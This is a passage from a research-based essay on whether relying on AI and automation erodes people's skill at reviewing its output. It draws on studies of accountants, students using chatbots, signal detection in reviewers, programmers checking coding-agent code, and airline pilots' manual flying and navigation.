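The firm's software automated fixed-asset accounting, which tracks the value of a company's buildings and equipment as they age. After the accountants had relied on it for several years, the firm replaced it with a less automated system. The accountants then found that they could not do the work without the old software, and Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* reports that this caused major problems for clients.

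Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a vicious circle. As the accountants relied more on the software, they and their managers became complacent. The accountants paid less attention to what the software was doing, made less effort to maintain their competence and checked its output less carefully. This reduced their understanding of the task, so they had to rely on the software even more. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". Neither the accountants nor their managers necessarily noticed the loss, because the work was still correct.

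This account matters for the review paradox because it describes accountants who got worse at checking the work as well as doing it. They remained responsible for figures whose origin they no longer understood. But the evidence that their checking declined comes from the researchers' reconstruction of events at one firm. Nobody had measured how many errors the accountants caught before and after they came to rely on the software.

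The case also mixes deskilling with never-skilling. The researchers count failing to develop relevant knowledge as skill erosion, so an accountant who joined after the software arrived could count as well as one who used to do the calculations by hand. Some of the trouble may have come from having to learn an unfamiliar replacement. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on what appears to be the same firm, also looks at how the staff recovered, so the loss was apparently not permanent. This fits the research on relearning, although clients had suffered before the staff recovered.

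### Experiments that take the AI away

A more direct way to test how AI affects people's skill is to give it to some of them at random, take it away and compare everyone's unaided performance. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some also had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and others had a tutor based on the same model. The tutor had the correct solutions and instructions to offer hints without revealing the answer.

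In practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only their books, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the book group, or about 27 points out of 100 compared with 32. The tutor group did about as well as the book group, so the tutor's hints prevented the harm but didn't improve exam results.

Wrong answers from the chatbot do not seem to be the main cause. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its logical errors lowered pupils' practice scores, but these pupils did not do significantly worse on the exam questions that matched the problems it got wrong. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and the researchers concluded that the main damage came from pupils using the chatbot as a crutch. If so,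 a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem, and might make it worse by giving pupils fewer reasons to think for themselves.

The pupils did not notice the effect either. The chatbot group did not think they had learned less, and the tutor group believed the tutor had significantly improved their exam results. People who judge how much practice they need by how well a session went would misjudge it.

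Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults, some of whom were doing tasks they could already do. In three experiments, 1,222 people worked on fractions or reading comprehension, some with AI help that the researchers then withdrew. In the reading experiment, everyone first had to answer a simple question unaided. One group then had GPT-5 for five problems and no help for the last three, while the other group never had AI. The AI group solved 76% of the last three problems and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for the other group.

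If skipped problems count as unsolved, skipping accounts for roughly half of the gap and wrong answers for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from an AI change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They also think that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of.

In one of the fraction experiments, people who asked the AI for answers directly did worse afterwards than everyone else, and worse than on their own first test. Participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this is not strong evidence that copying caused the worse results. The people who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task to begin with.

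Thirteen minutes is too short for an adult to forget how to read, so the reading result must have another cause, such as reduced effort or the disruption of losing a tool. The effect could wear off within the hour. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after withdrawing the AI and say they don't know how long the effect lasts. Even a brief effect would matter for review if it returned every day, because a reviewer who gives up sooner on code that is hard to follow will miss faults they have the skill to find.

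The school experiment shows a small case of never-skilling, in which the chatbot kept pupils from learning as much as they could have in that session. The book group scored only 32 out of 100 in the exam, so most pupils had not mastered these topics and had little established skill to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar shortfall in programmers learning an unfamiliar library. Neither result shows that experts lose what they already know, and Wu (2026) notes that few studies have examined how AI help affects individual skill over time.

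*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), by Anku Rani, Valdemar Danry and colleagues, reports a longer experiment that tested judging rather than producing. Over four weeks, 67 people decided whether news items were real or fake, discussed their judgements with an AI, and then judged new items on their own. Their accuracy was 21% higher on average with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their unaided accuracy had fallen by 15.3%.

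The participants practised judging for a month and got worse at it, which is evidence that reviewing alone does not maintain skill, at least when an AI helps. But the decline is relative to their own performance at the start, and they may also have grown bored or found the later items harder. With only 67 participants, the size of the decline is uncertain. A group that judged the same items for a month without AI would show how much of the decline came from the AI.

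Some experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on maths problems. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, against 1.85% for those who received none. This help was study material, like textbook hints, whereas the Turkish pupils could ask their chatbot to solve problems for them. Together with the results for the guided tutor, this suggests that the harm depends largely on whether people still have to work through the problem.

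### Why calculators did little harm

Most of the evidence on pocket calculators went against the fear that they would erode pupils' skills. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept up their pencil-and-paper skills, and average pupils often improved. The exception was the fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back basic skills. Aimee Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that calculators did not harm pupils' skills, even on tests taken without calculators.

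These bodies of evidence are much larger than any experiment with chatbots, and they count against the idea that handing part of a task to a machine must erode the skill. But the pupils still had arithmetic lessons and did sums by hand, whereas the review paradox concerns people who no longer produce the work themselves. The studies provide little evidence about what happens to an adult who does no long division for twenty years, and plenty of adults would struggle with it.

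A calculator also leaves the user to decide what to calculate. A pupil with a question about compound interest has to work out which numbers to multiply before using it. A chatbot can read the question, choose the method, do the sums and write up the answer, so the pupil practises nothing unless they choose to. The guided tutor in the Turkish experiment was the closest thing to a calculator, because it left pupils to do much of the reasoning, and it did no measurable harm either.

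People can safely forget long division partly because calculators almost never get it wrong. An absurd result usually comes from a mistyped number, which a rough estimate is enough to catch. A chatbot may use the wrong method or a false assumption, and a reviewer cannot catch those mistakes by estimating. If AI became as dependable as a calculator at some task, losing the skill to check it would matter much less. Until then, the calculator studies mainly support having people keep doing some of the work themselves, as schools did with arithmetic.

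## Is a missed error lost skill or lost attention?

A reviewer who misses more errors than they did last year may have lost skill, as the research on skill decay would predict. But their attention may have wandered, errors may have become so rare that they stopped expecting any, or they may have run out of time. Practice at writing code by hand could restore a lost skill, but it would not help an engineer who has to approve forty changes in one morning.

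*Keeping an Eye on AI* lists poor attention, motivation and training as separate reasons why overseers miss warning signs. The detection rate looks the same whichever of these is the cause. The paper treats monitoring as a problem in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they raise an alarm.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

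Suppose each piece of work looks suspicious to a reviewer to some degree. Faulty work looks more suspicious on average, but some of it looks less suspicious than some sound work. The reviewer flags a piece when its suspiciousness passes their threshold. Flagging a faulty piece is a hit, so the hit rate is the detection rate. Flagging a sound piece is a false alarm.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart sound and faulty work look to the reviewer:

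d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%. A reviewer who flags 80% of faulty pieces and 10% of sound ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. A reviewer who flags the same percentage of both has a d′ of zero.

The table shows three ways in which this reviewer's hit rate could fall to 60%.

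| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Stricter threshold | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
| Lost skill | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |
| A quarter of pieces approved unread | 60% | 7.5% | 1.7 |

A reviewer with a stricter threshold can still tell good work from bad as well as before, but wants more evidence before objecting. They miss more faults and also raise fewer false alarms about sound work. If their false alarm rate stays at 10% while they catch a smaller share of the faults, they have become worse at telling good work from bad.

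A test of reviewers has to include sound work as well as faulty work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that if a test scores only the faults caught, anyone who flags everything gets full marks. The test also needs plenty of faults, because someone who catches eight out of ten one month and six out of ten the next may just have been unlucky.

A stricter threshold can even be sensible. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should raise an alarm only if the piece is more likely to look this suspicious when faulty than when sound, by a factor of at least

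((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fault),

where p is again the share of work that is faulty. Suppose a missed fault costs between five and six times as much as a false alarm. If an AI then cuts the share of faulty work from 10% to 3%, the best threshold moves almost exactly from the first row of the table to the second. The reviewer now misses 40% of faults instead of 20%, but the escape rate falls from 2% to 1.2%, and nobody has lost any skill.

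### When lost attention looks like lost skill

A fall in d′ does not prove that a reviewer has lost skill. In the last row of the table, the reviewer approves a quarter of the pieces without reading them and checks the rest as well as before. Their d′ falls to 1.7, and a manager who saw only the figures might well conclude that the reviewer's skill had declined.

If a reviewer's d′, which measures how well they tell faulty work from sound work, has fallen from 2.1 to 1.5, a retest can help show whether they lost skill or attention. For the retest, the reviewer is rested, knows that the sample contains faults, has a reason to find them and gets enough time. If d′ returns to 2.1, the skill was still there. If it stays at 1.5, lost skill is the likelier explanation. Testers still have to count false alarms, because people who have been warned about faults flag more of everything, including sound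 work.

Recovery time is another clue, because attention can return after a break, whereas a lost skill returns only with practice. A threshold can also shift quickly. *How one block of trials influences the next* describes an experiment in which people's thresholds seemed to follow the last two or three dozen cases they had seen. In the paper's own results, though, the effect of one block of cases lasted throughout the next.

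Researchers can also test this by showing people the same items twice. A reviewer who misses 30% of faults through random lapses will miss only about 9% both times, while one who misses 30% because they don't know what those faults look like will miss the same ones again. Wolfe and Choi (2025) report in *Error-prone states in visual search* that people looking for a letter T among Ls miss 5–10% of clearly visible targets. In earlier work they cite, missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it again, so those errors were mostly lapses.

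How long someone has been reviewing also matters. Bainbridge described how vigilance declines over time, so a reviewer who does well for the first twenty minutes and badly after two hours has probably lost attention rather than skill.

### Watching a machine that usually works

The best-known experiment on automation complacency was too short for anyone to lose much skill. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had 24 adults use a simple flight simulator for two hours. Participants steered, managed fuel and were responsible for four gauges. After they had practised by hand for ten minutes, an automatic system took over the gauges. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the system missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice. The researchers told participants to concentrate on steering and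 fuel, but warned them that the system was not completely reliable.

One group's system caught a constant share of faults, either 14 out of 16 or 9 out of 16. The other group's system alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups had been about equally good at spotting faults by hand. After 40 minutes, the group with the alternating system was catching over 80% of the faults the system missed, while the group with the constant system still caught few.

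The main finding of this work is that people stopped checking a machine whose performance never changed, even when it missed nearly half of the faults. Within the steady group, it made no significant difference whether the system caught 88% of faults or 56%, though the subgroups were small, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. People often cite this work as evidence that reliable automation makes people complacent, but it didn't show that higher reliability made them more so.

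*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total. The gap in failure detection between steady and changeable automation appeared after about 20 minutes. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on having other work to do. An engineer who supervises three coding agents while answering messages is in a similar position, but a lawyer reading a single contract may not be.

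The 1992 experiment also shows why recovery time is an imperfect test. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the steady group improved but did not catch up with the other group. Perhaps the steady group's habit of ignoring the gauges was slow to fade, or the other group had had more practice at catching faults. So someone who is still struggling 20 minutes after the automation stops has not necessarily lost a skill.

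The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### When errors become rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

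Later studies mostly attribute this to a stricter threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's thresholds rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their sensitivity changed by only 0.13, which could easily be chance. Professional radiologists and baggage screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

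The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. The shift was also larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that people were right to report nothing there. Reviewers at work seldom get feedback this quickly, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect for them.

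*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* notes that people looking for a common target and a rare one in the same session miss the rare one more often. General tiredness or carelessness can't explain the whole effect, because it should make them miss both targets about equally often.

In the most realistic study, set in a hospital, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 without cancer into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms they read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at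 least one of the six, and seven were found by all six.

This is close to the warned retest described above, and it shows that experts can miss many faults they have the skill to find. A stricter threshold in the clinic may explain some of the difference, but it is unclear how much. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, so the radiologists may also have been less attentive in the clinic. With only 50 cancers, that gap could be chance. The consequences also differed, since a false alarm in the laboratory did not mean calling a healthy woman back for more tests.

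Very rare faults may be a worse problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Rarity and skill are hard to separate here, because a player who has hardly ever seen an item has had little chance to learn what it looks like. Some of these misses may therefore be a form of never-skilling.

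The worry is that when an AI makes fewer mistakes, reviewers become more likely to miss each one that remains. The evidence comes mainly from tasks where people look for objects in pictures, and judging a contract or a program involves more reasoning. But in any kind of review, weighing the consequences of a wrong judgement gives reviewers a reason to object less often as faults become rarer.

### Running out of time

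Time pressure can make reviewers miss more errors without changing their skill or their threshold for raising an alarm. Caruso and colleagues describe a theory in which people searching for something have a second threshold, which determines when they give up looking. A reviewer under time pressure stops earlier and misses any faults on the pages they haven't reached.

A test on an AI reviewer isolates the effect of checking less, because the model does not get tired or out of practice. Lijo planted errors in drafts based on companies' financial statements and limited how many lines of the original statements the AI could look up. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. People may not follow the same curve, but a manager who halves their review time should expect them to catch fewer errors too.

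Giving people more time does not always reduce misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets. Making people respond more slowly did not work. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also increased false alarms. However, *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* notes that the effect of letting people correct their last answer depends on how difficult the search is. Haste seems to explain some misses of rare targets, but not most.

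### People checking AI output

Recent experiments suggest that people miss many errors in AI output even when the errors are fairly common. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, about a quarter of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. Without a test of the same experts before they worked with AI, we can't tell whether the low score reflects lost skill, because the task may just be hard. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors.

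In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a silent defect in the other two. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, although the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions.

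The researchers traced where each attempt went wrong. Of the 43 defects that participants left unfixed:

- in 6 cases, they relied on the automatic checks alone;
- in 23, they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code;
- in 5, they tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered;
- in 5, they produced evidence of the defect and misread it;
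- in 4, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

In 29 of the 43 cases, the programmer never tested a specific requirement. This looks like a lack of effort, and some participants said it was, including one who explained that the tasks "felt low stakes". But a programmer who can't think of what might go wrong will also rerun the supplied example, so some of the 29 cases may come from a lack of skill. The five programmers who misread the evidence are clearer cases of a lack of skill.

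Skill did seem to matter. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants rated their own level, and the study compares people with different amounts of skill, so it doesn't directly show the effect of losing skill.

Attention probably also mattered. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. The share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. One session is too short to become much better at Python, so participants were probably checking more carefully, although they may also have learned what kind of defect to expect. The results also hint that vigilance fades fast. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.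 The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped them catch the defects they missed, because repairing a defect also takes time. Participants were usually confident even when they failed, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 failed tasks.

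The rarity of faults cannot explain these results, since the agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks. Reviewers might well do worse in ordinary work, where faults are rarer and nobody is watching.

### What would remain if nobody lost any skill

Reviewers who kept all their skill at producing the work would still watch a machine that performs steadily less closely while doing other work, object less readily as faults became rarer, and run out of time. Writing code by hand one day a week would not fix these problems, because they affect even people who practise every day. The Boston radiologists were working specialists, and they missed almost a third of the cancers.

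A good part of the review problem is therefore separate from the review paradox. Lost skill accounts for the faults that a reviewer would once have caught but now misses even when rested, warned and unhurried. If a firm's reviewers catch fewer errors after it adopts AI, that alone doesn't show that they have lost skill. The firm would also need to know how often they raise false alarms and how well they do when retested under those conditions.

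The two problems can still feed each other, as in the vicious circle that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described at the accounting firm.

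## What has automation done to pilots?

Airline pilots have supervised reliable automation for decades, and researchers have tested their skill and attention in flight simulators. This makes aviation a good place to look for skill loss caused by automation, although a pilot's job overlaps only partly with a reviewer's.

### What pilots do while the autopilot flies

Before take-off, the crew enters a route into the flight management computer as a list of places, altitudes and speeds. In the air, the computer tracks the aircraft's position and calculates when to turn or descend. The autopilot moves the controls, the autothrottle sets the engine power, and another system monitors the aircraft for faults.

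Pilots are expected to check the computer's work as it happens, according to *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014). When the computer calculates a new point to start descending, the crew should do a rough calculation of their own. When it turns onto a new course, they should compare the course with the chart.

Pilots interviewed for *Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018), a thesis on flight planning, said they let software do the exact calculations, estimated the answers themselves and looked for mismatches. Reviewing the software's work this way draws on the skill of producing it, because the rough estimate is a small version of the original task. The pilots thought beginners should learn to plan flights by hand first, because otherwise they might not notice when a figure looked wrong.

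But unlike most reviewers, a pilot who finds a fault may have to take over within seconds, so pilots need hand-flying skill even if it doesn't help them check the automation. We can therefore learn little about review from evidence that pilots have become clumsier at the controls. It matters more whether they have become worse at knowing where the aircraft is, what should happen next and which instrument to trust.

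### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner and colleagues tested both kinds of skill by putting 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and turning off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, 623 of them in the past year. An experienced copilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

To test hand flying, the researchers counted errors that would matter in a real flight, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude. As the pilots approached the airport area on autopilot, they made speed errors on 8% of assignments and altitude errors on 2%. When they steered by hand, they made altitude errors on 10%. They made speed errors on 23% with the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and on 15% without it. None of these differences was statistically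 significant.

On the final approach, they made few errors even without the flight director. Two of the 16 strayed too far from the correct descent path and one drifted too far to the side. They struggled more when they had to abandon the landing and climb away, which pilots call a missed approach. Without the flight director, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments, compared with 2 of 32 with it. (These figures come from the paper's table, and its text has the comparison the wrong way round.)

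Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots had kept their hand-flying skills reasonably well, though they were somewhat rusty. Only two of the 16 said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and flight director off.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer and its map. They had to use radio beacons and paper charts, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised.

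| Task without the computer | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Keeping to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

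Only one pilot made none of these errors. The pilots still knew how to work the radio equipment, since almost all of them tuned it correctly and reached the beacon. They made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture is "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also created three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would normally announce them. With one exception, every pilot remarked on every fault, but fewer followed up. When the altimeter lagged, 11 of the 16 compared it with another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their altitude, including all five who made no comparison. When the heading indicator was wrong, ten compared it with another and nine worked out the problem.

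In the third test, a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Fifteen pilots eventually diagnosed it, but fifteen also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots whose airline training had included practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better on any of the faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training covers only a few familiar failures.

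The study has no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can show which skills were weak but not how much they had declined. For that, Casner and colleagues rely on a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them flying for four months and then retested them. The pilots' control of the aircraft held up well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, credits Casner and colleagues with finding a 30% decline over four months and uses it to work out how often pilots should train. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot in a single day, and their paper contains no such finding.

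Some of the errors may reflect lost attention instead of lost skill. Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude that they had just read from the chart and said aloud. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. With the flight computer on, they were thinking about something else 20% of the time, compared with 5% when they had to navigate without it.

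Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues think these pilots had stopped following the flight when the computer was navigating, and so had lost the skill of navigating without it. That would be the same vicious circle as the accountants'. But the study had 16 pilots, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Easily distracted people may also have always been worse navigators. Momentary distraction during the test probably explains only a few of the errors, since the pilots seldom thought about anything else while they navigated unaided.

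### Does hand flying fade too?

Other research on hand flying is less reassuring. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation, and their performance was below the standard for an airline pilot's licence.

Gillen's result does not show that the pilots were once better, but studies that compare pilots with more and less recent practice suggest that practice matters. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, found no relation between pilots' total flying hours and how well they flew a demanding exercise by hand. But pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed more steadily (a correlation of 0.44) and moved the controls more calmly. Of the roughly 70 measures of performance Ebbatson tested, 12 were related to recent practice, compared with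 about four expected by chance.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains, who had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past month, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. The airline scheduled randomly chosen pilots for the test, which avoided the usual problem of confident pilots volunteering. Late in a simulated flight to Munich, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to land by hand.

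Seven of the captains and two of the first officers strayed further from the approach path than a licence test allows. That difference could just about be chance, but the captains' typical deviations were also more than twice as large, a gap too big to be chance. The captains had over four times as many flying hours, so experience had not prevented these deviations. However, they were 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft.

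*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), a larger study, helps to separate the effect of practice from the effects of age and rank. It tested 126 randomly selected pilots, including long-haul first officers and short-haul captains. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted their performance best. Recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. None of these studies followed the same pilots over time, but together they strongly suggest that hand-flying skills decline without practice.

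This result is closer to that of Casner and colleagues than the two studies' conclusions suggest. Haslbeck and colleagues counted an error when the needle that shows the approach path moved one dot from the centre, whereas Casner and colleagues counted one only when it reached the end of the scale. Even by that lenient standard, two of Casner's 16 pilots failed to hold the descent path without the flight director. Pilots can lose precision long before they lose control, so a study that counts only serious errors will miss much of that loss. The evidence that thinking skills fade *sooner* comes mainly from the 1971 experiment and from Casner's comparison of different tasks, in which the thinking tasks may have been harder.

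### Testing the thinking skills directly

Volz ran an experiment on the calculations pilots use to check a flight plan. Students with no flying experience learned to work out headings, distances and fuel on a manual flight computer, a kind of circular slide rule. They practised until they made no errors, then came back every two weeks for five tests. One group always used the slide rule, another alternated between it and a tablet that did the calculations, and a third used the tablet for the three middle tests. The table shows the average share of correct answers on the first and last tests, which everyone did by hand. Of the 59 students who started, 46 completed all five tests.

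| Tests in between | First test | Last test |
|---|---|---|
| Three by hand | 73% | 50% |
| One by hand, two with the tablet | 75% | 47% |
| Three with the tablet | 78% | 37% |

The group that relied on the tablet declined significantly more than the group that always worked by hand. The tablet group also took about ten minutes on the last test, compared with the manual group's seven, and found it more demanding. But the three groups' final scores did not differ significantly, so the evidence for lasting harm is weaker than it appears from the table.

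The students who always worked by hand also got worse, almost entirely in the first two weeks. They never found out which answers were wrong, so practice may have preserved their mistakes along with their skill. Firms that have people do some work by hand to maintain their skills would presumably get better results if someone marked the work.

Volz concluded that using the tablet did not count as practice. Consistent with this, scores on the second attempt by hand were lower the longer people had waited: 53% after two weeks, 45% after four and 37% after eight. But no group did nothing for eight weeks, so the tablet could have preserved a little skill. The students were beginners, as in many studies of skill decay, and they only had to operate the tablet, not check its answers. The experiment therefore shows that people can lose a skill while using a tool that replaces it, but not whether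 careful reviewing would have slowed the loss.

For the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Lubold, Finseth and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, compared three groups of eight experienced pilots: those flying regularly, those who had been away for 6–12 months and those away for 12–24 months. All flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles in a type of airliner they knew. Gathering information, combining it and estimating seemed to suffer more from time away than planning or communicating. Basic knowledge of how an aircraft flies held up better than knowledge of how the flight computer and autopilot work together.

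The review paradox is about losing the skill of doing the work by hand, but people can also lose the knowledge of automation they need to supervise it. Half of the pilots had trouble programming the computer to make the plane circle at a given point and checking that they had done it correctly, and this was unrelated to how long they had been away. This evidence is only suggestive, because each group had eight pilots and the results were based largely on what they said aloud. Lubold and colleagues also found that what pilots thought they had done did not always match what they did, so asking them whether they had become rusty would not be a reliable test.

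### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

Haslbeck and colleagues name two crashes as prominent signs of poor manual flying. The official investigations blamed lost skill less directly.

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying on autopilot at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice made its airspeed readings unreliable. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011) recounts that a co-pilot responded by raising the nose. The plane climbed to 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds as the plane fell towards the sea, and all 228 people aboard died in the crash.

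BEA, the French accident investigation agency, traced the Air France Flight 447 accident to the loss of airspeed readings and the crew's failure to follow the procedure for it. FlightGlobal quotes the agency as attributing the violent control movements to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". A lack of training in the delicate handling required at high altitude made this worse. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the jet by hand at that height. In DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012), the chief investigator said that the crew never understood that the plane was stalling.

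If the co-pilots had never learned to fly by hand at high altitude, the crash is a better example of never-skilling than of deskilling. They also failed to work out what was wrong from conflicting instruments, the kind of task that Casner's pilots later found hard. But BEA also pointed to the cockpit, which did not directly display the angle of the wings to the oncoming air, the most useful reading in a stall. Better displays might have helped a crew with the same skills.

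The second crash happened in clear weather on 6 July 2013, when Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit a seawall, killing three people. In its 2014 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot flying had unintentionally switched off the automatic control of airspeed. The crew then failed to notice how slow they were and took too long to abandon the landing. The board also blamed the complexity of the automation, poor explanations of it in the manuals and training, inadequate training in visual approaches, and fatigue.

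The board did connect the crash to a lack of practice. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use as much automation as possible, and the board thought this pilot might have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had flown by hand more often. This is close to the review paradox, because practice would have helped him notice the error as well as correct it. But he was also still learning to fly the 777 and misunderstood how its automation worked. The investigators had no measurement of how well he flew by hand before he relied on automation, so they could not say how much skill he had lost.

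Leonidov, of VietJet Air, identified 73 accidents and incidents between 2010 and 2024 in which crews lost control of an airliner. In 41 of them, contributing factors included poor manual flying, slow recognition of what the aircraft was doing or wrong control inputs. The count does not show that automation caused these 41 events, because it combines lost skill with skill that pilots never had and mistakes they made because they were startled or tired.

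### Why flying became safer anyway

Airline travel became far safer over the same period. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents among 40.6 million flights in 2024.

Automation accounts for only part of the roughly 39-fold fall in risk to passengers, because engines, weather forecasts, collision warnings and training also improved. But the record shows that any loss of flying skill has been too small to outweigh the other changes. By the same arithmetic as for escape rates, even crews twice as likely as those of the 1970s to fail in an emergency would produce the same record if emergencies were about 78 times rarer.

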